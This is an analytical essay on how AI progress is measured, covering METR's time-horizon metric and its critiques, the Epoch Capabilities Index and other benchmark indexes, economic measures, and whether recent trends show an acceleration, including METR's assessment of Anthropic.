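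An error that grows with task length would be more damaging, because it would change the slope. ErnestScribbler points out that if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, the long tasks would look too short, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. The public data can't be used to test this. Kwa reports a related concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that a consistent bias in estimates of task length could distort how much growth sped up in 2025, since most of the long tasks have estimated lengths.

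A robust estimate of the past doubling time also doesn't determine how time horizons will grow. Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), fitted four reasonable models to the version 1.1 data. The models fit the existing data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### Equal multiples of time are unequal steps

METR's chart has a logarithmic axis, so every doubling of the horizon takes up the same height. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested whether these two increases are equally difficult for AI.

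METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian instead let the data determine the shape of this relationship, requiring only that longer tasks be no easier on average. They first estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the successes and failures of 26 models, using item response theory, which estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. They then related difficulty to human time.

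The result is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 20 minutes is barely harder for a model than one that takes 3 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Suppose, for example, that a 3-minute task has a difficulty of 5.0, a 30-minute task 5.4 and a 5-hour task 8.0. A model whose ability rises from 5.0 to 5.4 gets a horizon ten times as long. To multiply its horizon by ten again, it has to gain 2.6, more than six times as much, but the chart would show the two increases as equal steps.

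Nguyen and Fithian also checked that the bend was not just an artifact of fitting a flexible curve. They repeatedly hid about a fifth of the task families, fitted the curves to the rest and predicted results on the hidden tasks. Their predictions were more accurate on average than those of a slightly improved version of METR's method on all 12 measures they used. The improvement came mainly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new horizon estimates for these models fall outside METR's original 95 per cent intervals. For most individual models, however, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

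Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of each model's ability, rescaled to fit METR's axis, and got almost exactly METR's trend (R² = 0.996, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their own corrected horizons matched that trend less closely. By forcing a straight line through the flat stretch, METR seems to have produced a good chart of software ability whose units in the middle of the range are not quite human minutes.

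Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect the nearly straight relation to continue for tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR's fitting method would not reveal any new bends there.

### Hours and ability

A more radical criticism is that the exponential trend results from measuring tasks by how long they take people. Human completion time may grow exponentially with difficulty, in which case a model that improved by equal steps would still show exponential growth in hours. For example, if each extra level of difficulty doubles the time a person needs, and a model gains one level every four months, its time horizon doubles every four months even though it improves at a constant rate.

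Comparing time horizons in doublings gives a far more plausible picture of progress than comparing them in hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gives horizons of about 5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months apart. If hours measured ability directly, this seven-hour gain would be a bigger advance than the five-hour gain from the first language models to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone would accept. In doublings, the step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is 1.3, while the rise from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Opus 4.5's 5 hours is 6.4.

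Nguyen and Fithian's results support much of this criticism. Outside the flat stretch, difficulty for AI rises roughly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, and the same test results can be plotted as exponential growth in hours or as nearly linear growth in ability. The steep curve of hours on a linear axis is therefore not evidence that ability is growing exponentially.

The ability scale, however, gets its equal steps from the S-shaped curve that links ability to the chance of success. Nguyen and Fithian chose that curve because it is standard and works well, but another curve could stretch one part of the scale and compress another, so a straight line on this scale doesn't establish that ability is really growing in a straight line. The seven-hour gap could also be close to zero or far larger, because Cotra gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

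Defenders of the time horizon can accept all of this, because people care about time whether or not it measures ability. Hours form a ratio scale, so "tasks twice as long" has a clear meaning. A company that pays engineers by the hour also cares whether a model can do a day's work or a week's. Kwa defends the measure on these grounds, as a way to make benchmark results intuitive.

Forecasts in this unit are also easier to check than a forecast of "substantial progress". In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one in five chance that it would exceed 40. Within weeks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 made her forecast look much too cautious.

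The value of a model does not rise in proportion to its horizon. Kwa points out that some work is worth handing over only if the model succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. GPT-5's fitted curve reaches that level for tasks a little over one minute long. This figure is an extrapolation, and METR has far too few tasks to measure such reliability. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work that can be automated, because a model that fails less often may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

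### Other kinds of work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people it times have little background knowledge. A two-hour task is one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, so someone who knows the project might need less time. The tasks also have clear goals that a program can check. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test does.

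In a follow-up study, METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the length of the horizons varied widely. Horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were poor at processing images. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. If a model's horizon is four hours in one kind of work and four minutes in another, no single horizon can represent both.

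Nathan Witkin, who wrote the essay *Against the METR Graph*, doubts that similar growth rates in different fields are independent evidence. In comments at Transformer, he objects that many of the other benchmarks also rely on guessed human times, that their tasks are just as unrealistic, and that AI companies train their models hard on all of them. These are fair objections to treating the fields as separate confirmations, but they do less to explain why the levels differ so much between fields.

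In some fields the method cannot measure a trend, because the time a task takes humans barely predicts whether a model will solve it. METR found this with questions about videos. Nguyen and Fithian report that Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found the same weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Even in software, the relationship does not always hold. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark it built from paid freelance jobs. Price should roughly follow the hours of work involved, and Kwa says he still does not know why it failed to predict success.

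A time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50 per cent. If success hardly falls with length, a tiny improvement can move that point from minutes to days. Such a flat relation doesn't mean that models are weak in a field or that they are not improving, but the share of tasks they solve would be a more informative measure.

The November update tested judgment directly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations in one task, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, the models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. The likely reason, according to the article, is that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. It has driven progress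 in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. So the horizon has grown fastest on the tasks that are easiest both to train on and to test.

How far this carries over to ordinary work is disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projected horizons with data OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At 80 per cent success, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October. Naam had to derive the projected horizons from a capability index, so the ratios reflect any error in that conversion as well as the real difference between test tasks and work inside a company.

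## Capability indexes built from many benchmarks

METR's time horizon comes from one suite of tasks, mostly in software, and by spring 2026 the best models were nearly too capable for the suite to measure. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that leading models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Hard tests likewise fail to separate weak models. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much better, while o1 and o3 would both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

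So no single benchmark can cover the whole record of AI progress. Capability indexes are meant to overcome this limit by combining many benchmarks into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI launched in 2025.

### How the Epoch index works

The index is an application of item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of exam questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

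score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Turning the formula round gives the distance between a model and a benchmark:

C − D = (1/α) × ln(score / (1 − score)).

Suppose that α is 1 and that two models score 88 and 27 per cent. The first model is ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.99 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and the second is about one unit below it, since ln(0.27/0.73) = −0.99. The models are about three units apart.

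The same two scores can imply different distances between models on the index, depending on the benchmark's slope. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on the index, 145.4 points, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Two models that score 88 and 27 per cent are 37 index points apart if the benchmark is WeirdML, but 14 if it is ARC-AGI.

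Nobody knows the difficulties or slopes in advance, so a computer program estimates them together with the capabilities by looking for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. This also makes it possible to compare models that have never been tested on the same benchmark. If model Y is three units above X on one benchmark, and Z is three units above Y on a harder one, then Z is six units above X. With slopes of 1 and the same pairs of scores, the formula predicts that Z would get 99 per cent on the easier benchmark and X would get 2 per cent on the harder one, so neither benchmark alone would measure the gap well.

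Ho and colleagues fitted the original version to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but had scores for only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible pairs, about a fifth. The current index is larger, with 41 benchmarks in June 2026 (Epoch AI, *Overview*) and 242 models by late November (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.2*). A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent to be included, because scores nearer 0 or 100 carry little information. Some scores come from developers, who may pick flattering ones. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

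The benchmark data do not determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1, which gave GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 one of 2.65. The published index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which puts GPT-4 at about 126. GPT-5 is 66 per cent above GPT-4 on the first scale and 19 per cent above it on the second, but both percentages are meaningless because they depend on where the zero was set.

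Epoch AI gives these scores for some well-known models:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 96.0 | 85.6–103.4 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 153.3–156.6 |
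| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. By late November 2026 the top score was 173, which is 23 points above the score of GPT-5, released less than sixteen months earlier. GPT-5.2 ranked second when OpenAI released it in December 2025 and 44th less than a year later. GPT-4 led for about a year, but Epoch AI reports that no model since has led for as long as four months.

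### Averaging chosen tests

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method. Version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter of the score, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Every model takes the same tests, and anyone can follow how the results are combined into a score.

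The weights set how much a gain on one benchmark counts relative to a gain on another. A set of simulated office projects, scored by Elo rating, makes up 15 per cent of the index. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a gain of 200 Elo points adds 1.5 points to the index. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, makes up 10 per cent, so a gain of 15 percentage points on it also adds 1.5 points. No experiment shows that these two improvements are equally large. Artificial Analysis chose the weights, and a customer with different needs could reasonably choose others.

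An average also weights gains near the top or bottom of a benchmark's scale differently from the Epoch index. In an average, an improvement from 27 to 50 per cent on one benchmark counts as 23 points, and an improvement from 88 to 95 per cent counts as 7. In the logistic formula these steps are almost equal, at 0.99 and 0.95 units. The formula gives more credit for removing the last few errors, on the assumption that a model has to improve a great deal to do so.

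When models approach the maximum score on the tests in an averaged index, its publisher has to replace the tests, and scores from before and after the change are no longer directly comparable. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on 9 June 2026, but listed it at 60 a week later under version 4.1 of its index. The Epoch index avoids jumps of this size by fitting old and new benchmarks together, although its past scores shift slightly with each new fit. This advantage depends on its formula correctly representing distances on the capability scale.

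### Is one point always the same size?

Epoch AI describes its index's scale as linear, meaning that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Absolute values are meaningless, but a steeper trend indicates faster progress. Other quantities need not rise in proportion to the index. When the index launched, for instance, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon.

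The first objection to this claim is that the raw data are percentages, and only the logistic curve converts them into distances. Statisticians use this curve because it is convenient and usually fits well, but other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores about as well and give different distances. One is the Gompertz curve, which rises quickly from the bottom and approaches the top slowly.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a Gompertz curve. It considers a question that a model answers correctly only if it gets each of T tokens right. If L is the average loss above its floor, the chance of a correct answer is about e^(−LT). L falls as a power of training compute, so accuracy plotted against the logarithm of compute follows a Gompertz curve.

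Three hypothetical models, released a year apart, score 5, 50 and 95 per cent on the same benchmark. The table sets the distance between the first and last models at 10 points. The third row uses the Gompertz curve rotated by 180 degrees, so that it leaves the bottom slowly and reaches the top quickly.

| Curve | First year (5% to 50%) | Second year (50% to 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 5.0 | 5.0 |
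| Gompertz | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Reversed Gompertz | 6.4 | 3.6 |

Three curves pass exactly through the same three scores, but one represents steady progress, another an acceleration of 78 per cent and the third a marked slowdown. Because all three fit exactly, no further testing on this benchmark could decide between them.

Scores from other benchmarks, such as a harder test, could help show which curve fits better, but only if every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from its position and steepness. There is little reason to expect that. For example, if half of a test's problems were easy and half were very hard, its curve would have a long flat stretch at 50 per cent.

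If each benchmark can have a curve of its own shape, the scores determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them. Replacing every capability C with f(C), where f is any function that always increases, such as the exponential, leaves every predicted score unchanged as long as each benchmark's curve is adjusted to compensate. The scores therefore cannot show whether C or f(C) is the true scale.

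Benchmark authors also write tests to distinguish between current models, since a test that every model passes or fails attracts little interest. As companies trained models to reason, authors wrote more tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. A general index that includes these tests gradually gives more weight to reasoning, and reasoning models will climb faster on it than they would have on a fixed mixture of tests. Epoch AI finds that growth in the highest score sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024. Some of that acceleration could come from the change in the tests, and a better curve would not remove that part.

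So the index ranks models fairly reliably, but the distances between their scores depend on its assumptions. The ranking is also uncertain near the top. In one of Epoch AI's tables from 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro leads Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0, and in another Claude Fable 5 leads by 162.5 to 161.7. The two models' uncertainty intervals overlap almost completely.

The distances are still useful despite this argument. When many benchmarks overlap, the top of one benchmark's range covers the middle or bottom of another's, and errors in the curve partly cancel. The distances also changed little when the data and statistical method changed. In the original fit, the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was 1.14 times as large as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and in the current index it is 1.08 times as large. Both versions use the logistic curve, however, so their agreement is not evidence for the curve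 itself. A long rise like the one in the table of scores would appear under any reasonable curve, but a moderate bend in it might not.

### Prediction without true distances

The best defence of the index is that a measure with conventional units can still be useful for prediction. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60 per cent of the models in METR's data, and tested it on the rest. The fit was good (R² = 0.85). The median R² was only 0.62 across the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same exercise.

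The rule of thumb that 5 points double the time horizon was also reasonably accurate for a later model. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes on METR's version 1.1 suite. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 5 points higher than GPT-5 on the index, so the rule implies a horizon of about 7 hours. METR estimated 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

Predicting a model's time horizon from its index score doesn't require the index to have equal steps. If someone stretched the top half of the index, the line relating it to time horizons would bend, but the predicted horizon for each model would stay the same. Extrapolating into the future does depend on the scale, because a trend that is straight on the original index would be curved on the stretched one, and straight-line extrapolation would give different forecasts on the two scales. A straight line through past progress is no evidence for an index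 that was chosen to produce one, but an index fixed in advance gains some support if later progress stays on the line.

An early-warning system would also need the distances between scores. Epoch AI reports that, in simulated data, its method detects a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. It proposes watching for such a jump in case AI systems start to automate AI research. If a new set of benchmarks can produce a similar jump, the system may raise a false alarm.

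### The comparison with intelligence tests

Epoch AI compares its index to an IQ test, and the comparison fits in several ways. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so psychologists can summarise many results in one number. AI models show the same tendency across benchmarks. Both numbers predict performance on tasks outside the test, and both use scales set by convention. IQ tests traditionally convert a person's rank into a position on a bell curve with an average of 100. Someone who does better than 84 per cent of people scores 115, and someone who does better than 97.7 per cent scores 130. The two 15-point steps are equal because the test's designers defined them that way. The psychologist Joel Michell has long argued that psychologists assume that what they study is quantitative without having tested this.

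IQ tests are mainly used to compare people of the same age at the same time, and a rank is enough for that. The Epoch index is mainly used to compare models over time, and IQ scores are hardest to interpret when they are compared that way. They rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, and psychologists still disagree about how much of the rise came from greater intelligence and how much from people getting better at the kind of thinking the tests reward. The closest parallel to the index is when school examiners try to put tests for different ages on one scale. Depending on the method they use, the gap between strong and weak pupils can appear to grow or shrink as pupils get older.

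There is also less data on AI models than on people. An intelligence test can contain hundreds of questions that thousands of people have answered. The Epoch index treats each benchmark as a single question, so it has 41 questions and a few hundred models, and most of the answers are missing. Researchers could fill the gaps if somebody paid for the tests, because they can run a model as often as they like without it getting tired or remembering the questions.

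A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score even if it is very capable in its field.

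### The comparison with thermometers

The history of thermometry is more encouraging, because it starts from the same difficulty. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how early thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer reads 50 °C, one filled with alcohol reads about 44 and one filled with water about 26, because each liquid expands unevenly in its own way. Investigators seemed to need a true thermometer already to find out which liquid expanded most evenly.

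Physicists resolved this circularity in steps. In the eighteenth century Jean-André De Luc mixed equal amounts of hot and cold water, assumed that the mixture's temperature should be halfway between theirs, and found that mercury thermometers came closest to showing this. In the 1840s Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Air thermometers passed this test, but mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature by the work that an ideal heat engine could do, without reference to any particular substance. He and James Joule measured how far real gases departed from ideal behavior, so that physicists could use the new theory to correct the air thermometer, from which it had partly developed.

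AI researchers could apply Regnault's test now by dividing the benchmarks into two halves, fitting an index to each, and checking whether the two indexes agree on both the ranking of models and the distances between them. The existing index has partly passed a similar test, since its relation to the logarithm of METR's time horizons is nearly linear. However, METR's method also uses a logistic curve, and its tasks resemble some of the benchmarks in the index, so the two measures may share errors.

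The comparison fails at De Luc's experiment, in which he mixed water at two temperatures to make water halfway between them. No known way of combining two AI models yields one halfway between them in capability, so "halfway" has no meaning outside the index. Freezing and boiling water are also events that anyone can reproduce, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are commercial products that their makers can withdraw.

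The nearest thing to a theory is the relation between capability and training compute. Fogelson and colleagues note that the capability scale rises with the logarithm of compute, as their account of errors would suggest, which gives the scale some connection to a quantity outside the tests. But better methods keep changing how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and benchmark scores are part of the evidence for that change. AI research does not yet have anything comparable to the theory of heat engines that physicists had in 1850, which did not depend on thermometers being right.

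### Levelled off or still growing

Fogelson and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech research group distinguish bounded measures, which have a maximum, from unbounded ones. A benchmark score is bounded at 100 per cent, while time horizons and the Epoch index have no maximum.

Suppose a task consists of n steps, each of which fails with probability ε, and one failure ruins the whole task. The chance of success is (1 − ε)^n, so the longest task that the model completes half the time has

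n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69/ε steps.

| Failure rate per step | Success on a 10-step task | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 7 steps |
| 1% | 90% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 99% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 6,931 steps |

A chart of the middle column levels off after the second row, while a chart of the last column keeps growing tenfold. Both accurately describe the same model getting better at the same task. That improvement may require much more compute. At the rate of pretraining gains that Fogelson and colleagues take from the Chinchilla work, halving the error rate needs about 90 times as much training compute.

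The right measure depends on what the user wants from the model. For example, one software engineer might check an AI agent's code every few hours and want it to be correct at each check, while another wants to hand over the longest possible job. The first engineer will eventually see little difference between the best models, but the second will keep seeing differences. Similarly, any cheap smartphone can now defeat the world chess champion, so better chess programs no longer win more games against people, although they still beat older programs.

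Fogelson and colleagues use the distinction to ask whether developers with small budgets will catch up. They compare one developer whose effective compute grows by a factor of a each year with a richer one whose effective compute grows by a larger factor, b. If P is performance and C₀ the starting compute, the gap after t years is

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀).

On any bounded measure, this gap eventually shrinks to zero because both developers approach the same maximum. On an unbounded measure where performance grows reasonably smoothly, the gap shrinks to zero only if that growth is slower than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The Epoch index appears to grow faster than that, with the logarithm of compute, so the gap would persist. Two analysts using different measures could therefore study the same companies and both be right when one reports that the gap is closing and the other that it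 is widening. This result applies to the long run, and gaps on bounded measures usually widen before they close.

A bounded measure is better for some policy questions. If the danger is that a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, most of the harm may become possible once the model is reliable enough, and further points on an unbounded scale add little. The number of computer systems that a criminal can attack at once has no such ceiling.

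### Revenue and productivity

Economic measures avoid the question of what a point of capability is worth, and a dollar is defined independently of any AI test. Fogelson and colleagues call revenue a "singularly important metric" because companies can keep expanding their computing capacity only if their revenue grows enough to pay for it.

Revenue is price multiplied by quantity, though, and neither follows capability closely. Suppose a company sells a million completed tasks at $13 each. A year later it can offer the same tasks for $1 each, roughly the fall in cost that Roodman and Bye found for a given benchmark score, and customers buy 13 million of them. Revenue is $13 million in both years, although the AI does 13 times as much work. Revenue can also rise sharply without any improvement in models, because more people have heard of them or a competitor has gone out of business. A slightly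 better model may attract most of the customers, so the best model can earn ten times as much as the next best without being ten times as capable.

Productivity, the output of each hour of work, comes closer to what most people hope to get from AI, but it responds more slowly to AI progress and changes in it are harder to attribute to AI. The best model's time horizon rose from about one hour to about five during 2025, but METR's trials found software engineers anywhere from roughly 20 per cent slower with AI to roughly 20 per cent faster, and the faster result came with many caveats. The engineers had to learn when to trust the tools, and some of the benefit may have been more pleasant work rather than higher output.

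Economists saw a similar delay with computers. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s. Anyone using productivity to track progress in computers would have missed two decades of rapid improvement in chips.

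## Whether the trends form one record or several regimes

Parameter counts, training compute and base-model loss each tracked the ability of the best models for a few years and then stopped doing so. Climate scientists could join ice-core data to direct air measurements because both give the mole fraction of carbon dioxide. To build one long record of AI progress, researchers would need a comparable link between their quantities, or a single output measure that covers the whole period.

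### The case for several regimes

A regime is a period in which one quantity tracks progress by a stable relation. The argument that AI has passed through several regimes has four premises:

1. Each quantity tracked progress only for a time.
2. It stopped when developers changed how they improved their models.
3. No fixed exchange rate converts one quantity into the next.
4. A single record needs either the same quantity throughout or a fixed exchange rate between its parts.

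If all four are true, AI progress has no single record.

Parameter counts fit the pattern well. They ranked models while developers trained each one on about 300 billion tokens, but failed once Chinchilla's developers used the same compute to train a smaller model on more data. Pretraining compute then served as a guide until late 2024, when OpenAI released o1. That model outscored GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released two months later with far more pretraining. But new methods do not explain every change in what analysts plot. OpenAI stopped disclosing parameter counts with GPT-4, so analysts would have had to stop using them anyway.

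The argument depends mainly on the claim about exchange rates, which can be checked numerically. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold every 17 months. On METR's version 1.1 suite, time horizons grew 3.6-fold a year across all models since 2019, but 17-fold a year across models since 2024. A tenfold rise in compute therefore accompanied a sixfold rise in the horizon over the long run, but a nearly 60-fold rise in the recent period. Predictions of horizons after 2024 that applied the long-run rate to compute would have been too low by a factor of nine for each tenfold increase in compute.

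### The case for one continuous trend

Moore's law is the usual precedent for treating the trends as one record. Chipmakers replaced one kind of transistor with another several times as each reached its limits, and later switched from flat transistors to upright fins, but the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. On this view, bigger models, more data and reinforcement learning are AI's successive technologies, and it makes more sense to plot what models can do than to follow any one of them. METR's original chart supports this view, since the length of tasks that models could complete doubled about every seven months from GPT-2 to early 2025, including through the switch to Chinchilla's recipe.

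Transistor counts are an imperfect precedent for measuring AI progress. People can count transistors today just as they could in 1971, but nobody can count units of AI ability. In the mid-2000s, clock speeds stopped rising while transistor counts kept doubling, so programs that ran on a single processor core no longer sped up at the old rate. An output measure for AI would first have to be continuous, and even then its relation to useful work could change, as the relation between transistor counts and speed did.

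### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four output measures for a change of pace: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from individual mathematics questions, and a similar index for WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each, where y is the measure and t is the number of years since the first observation.

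| Curve | Formula | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump and a change of pace |
| Piecewise linear | A line with at most one bend | A change of pace at some date |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Acceleration whose strength depends on p |
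| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Gains that grow by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite value at time t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so the researchers judged the curves by their predictions. They fitted each one to the data up to a cut-off date, compared its forecasts with all later results, then moved the cut-off forward by one observation and repeated the test. They ranked the curves mainly by their typical error over the six months after each cut-off. The earliest cut-off was January 2024 for the time horizon and January 2025 for WeirdML.

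The pace of releases could distort such a test, because a company that splits one improvement into five releases produces more data points. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways. One version used only models that set a record when they came out, and another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave a best score for every day, one by holding each record flat until the next and the other by drawing a straight line between records. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

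Fitting separate trend lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts on the capability index, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep as the line for other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line for all models gave the best forecasts.

The study is good evidence against a constant pace on the three measures that sped up, but it does not establish the new rate. When the researchers dropped single observations or blocks of data, several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on any one measure. The best-performing curve also had an advantage because it used each model's type as well as its date. The label "reasoning" covers several changes that developers made within a few months, namely more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought. Epoch AI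 warns that the speed-up may not extend to other work because the three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics.

### Whether the tests caused the break

The break may instead come from joining easy tests to harder ones that separate models more sharply. Long tasks tend to separate models more because they have many steps. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 95 to 99 per cent, its score on 20-step tasks rises from 36 to 82 per cent.

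METR's suite combines very short software tasks, about a quarter of the total, with longer ones. Suppose that a model's true ability rises by one unit every year, and that each unit raises the log odds of success by 0.5 on the short tasks and by 1 on the long ones. If an analyst fits a single slope of 0.75 log odds per unit to all the tasks, the measured pace will double from 0.5/0.75 = 0.67 units a year while models are working through the short tasks to 1/0.75 = 1.33 once they reach the long ones, even though the true pace is constant.

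This would also explain why counting every short task as solved lowered Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. Without those failures, a single curve no longer has to fit data with two different slopes.

The objection is weaker against the Epoch index, which estimates a slope for each benchmark. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones on average, and the index allows for that. But without the statistical penalty that shrinks the slopes, the ratio is about 2. If 2 is right, the index overstates gains on newer tests by about a third compared with gains on older ones. That distortion is much too small to make a line two or three times as steep. The growing share of reasoning tests could add to it by tilting the index towards what reasoning models do best.

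Some observations would separate the two explanations.

| Observation | If better training caused the break | If the joined tests caused it |
|---|---|---|
| One unchanged mathematics or coding test with a wide range, used since 2023 | Break | No break |
| An index of many tests in fields that reinforcement learning has neglected | No break | Break, if the newer tests are steeper |
| Non-reasoning models strong enough for the newer tests | Old pace | Faster pace |
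| WeirdML V2 | No break | No break |

WeirdML, the only measure without a break, is compatible with both explanations. Epoch AI suggests that it shows no break because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at its unusual conditions, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Under the other explanation, it shows no break because it is a single test with a fairly gentle slope, rather than several tests joined together. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real break.

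The evidence on non-reasoning models favours Epoch AI. These models have continued to gain about 6 points a year on the capability index, compared with 14 for the highest score overall, and some of them, such as GPT-4.5, were strong enough for the newer tests. A tilt in the index could explain part of this difference, but not o1's leap over GPT-4o on a single mathematics exam, AIME. So the jump in late 2024 was real, at least in mathematics. It is less certain how much faster progress became afterwards, because a test like AIME soon becomes too easy to measure the rate of improvement, and Epoch AI had few benchmarks that covered a long enough range of models.

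### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A second possible break dates from late 2025, and the best evidence for it comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is based on eleven weeks METR staff spent at the company between August and October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, but did not test the unreleased models.

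Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's judgement that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The public part of the evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

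The interval covers errors in the models' scores but not the choice of models, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit about equally well. Including models from all developers lowers the ratio to 1.4. METR suggested this drop could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

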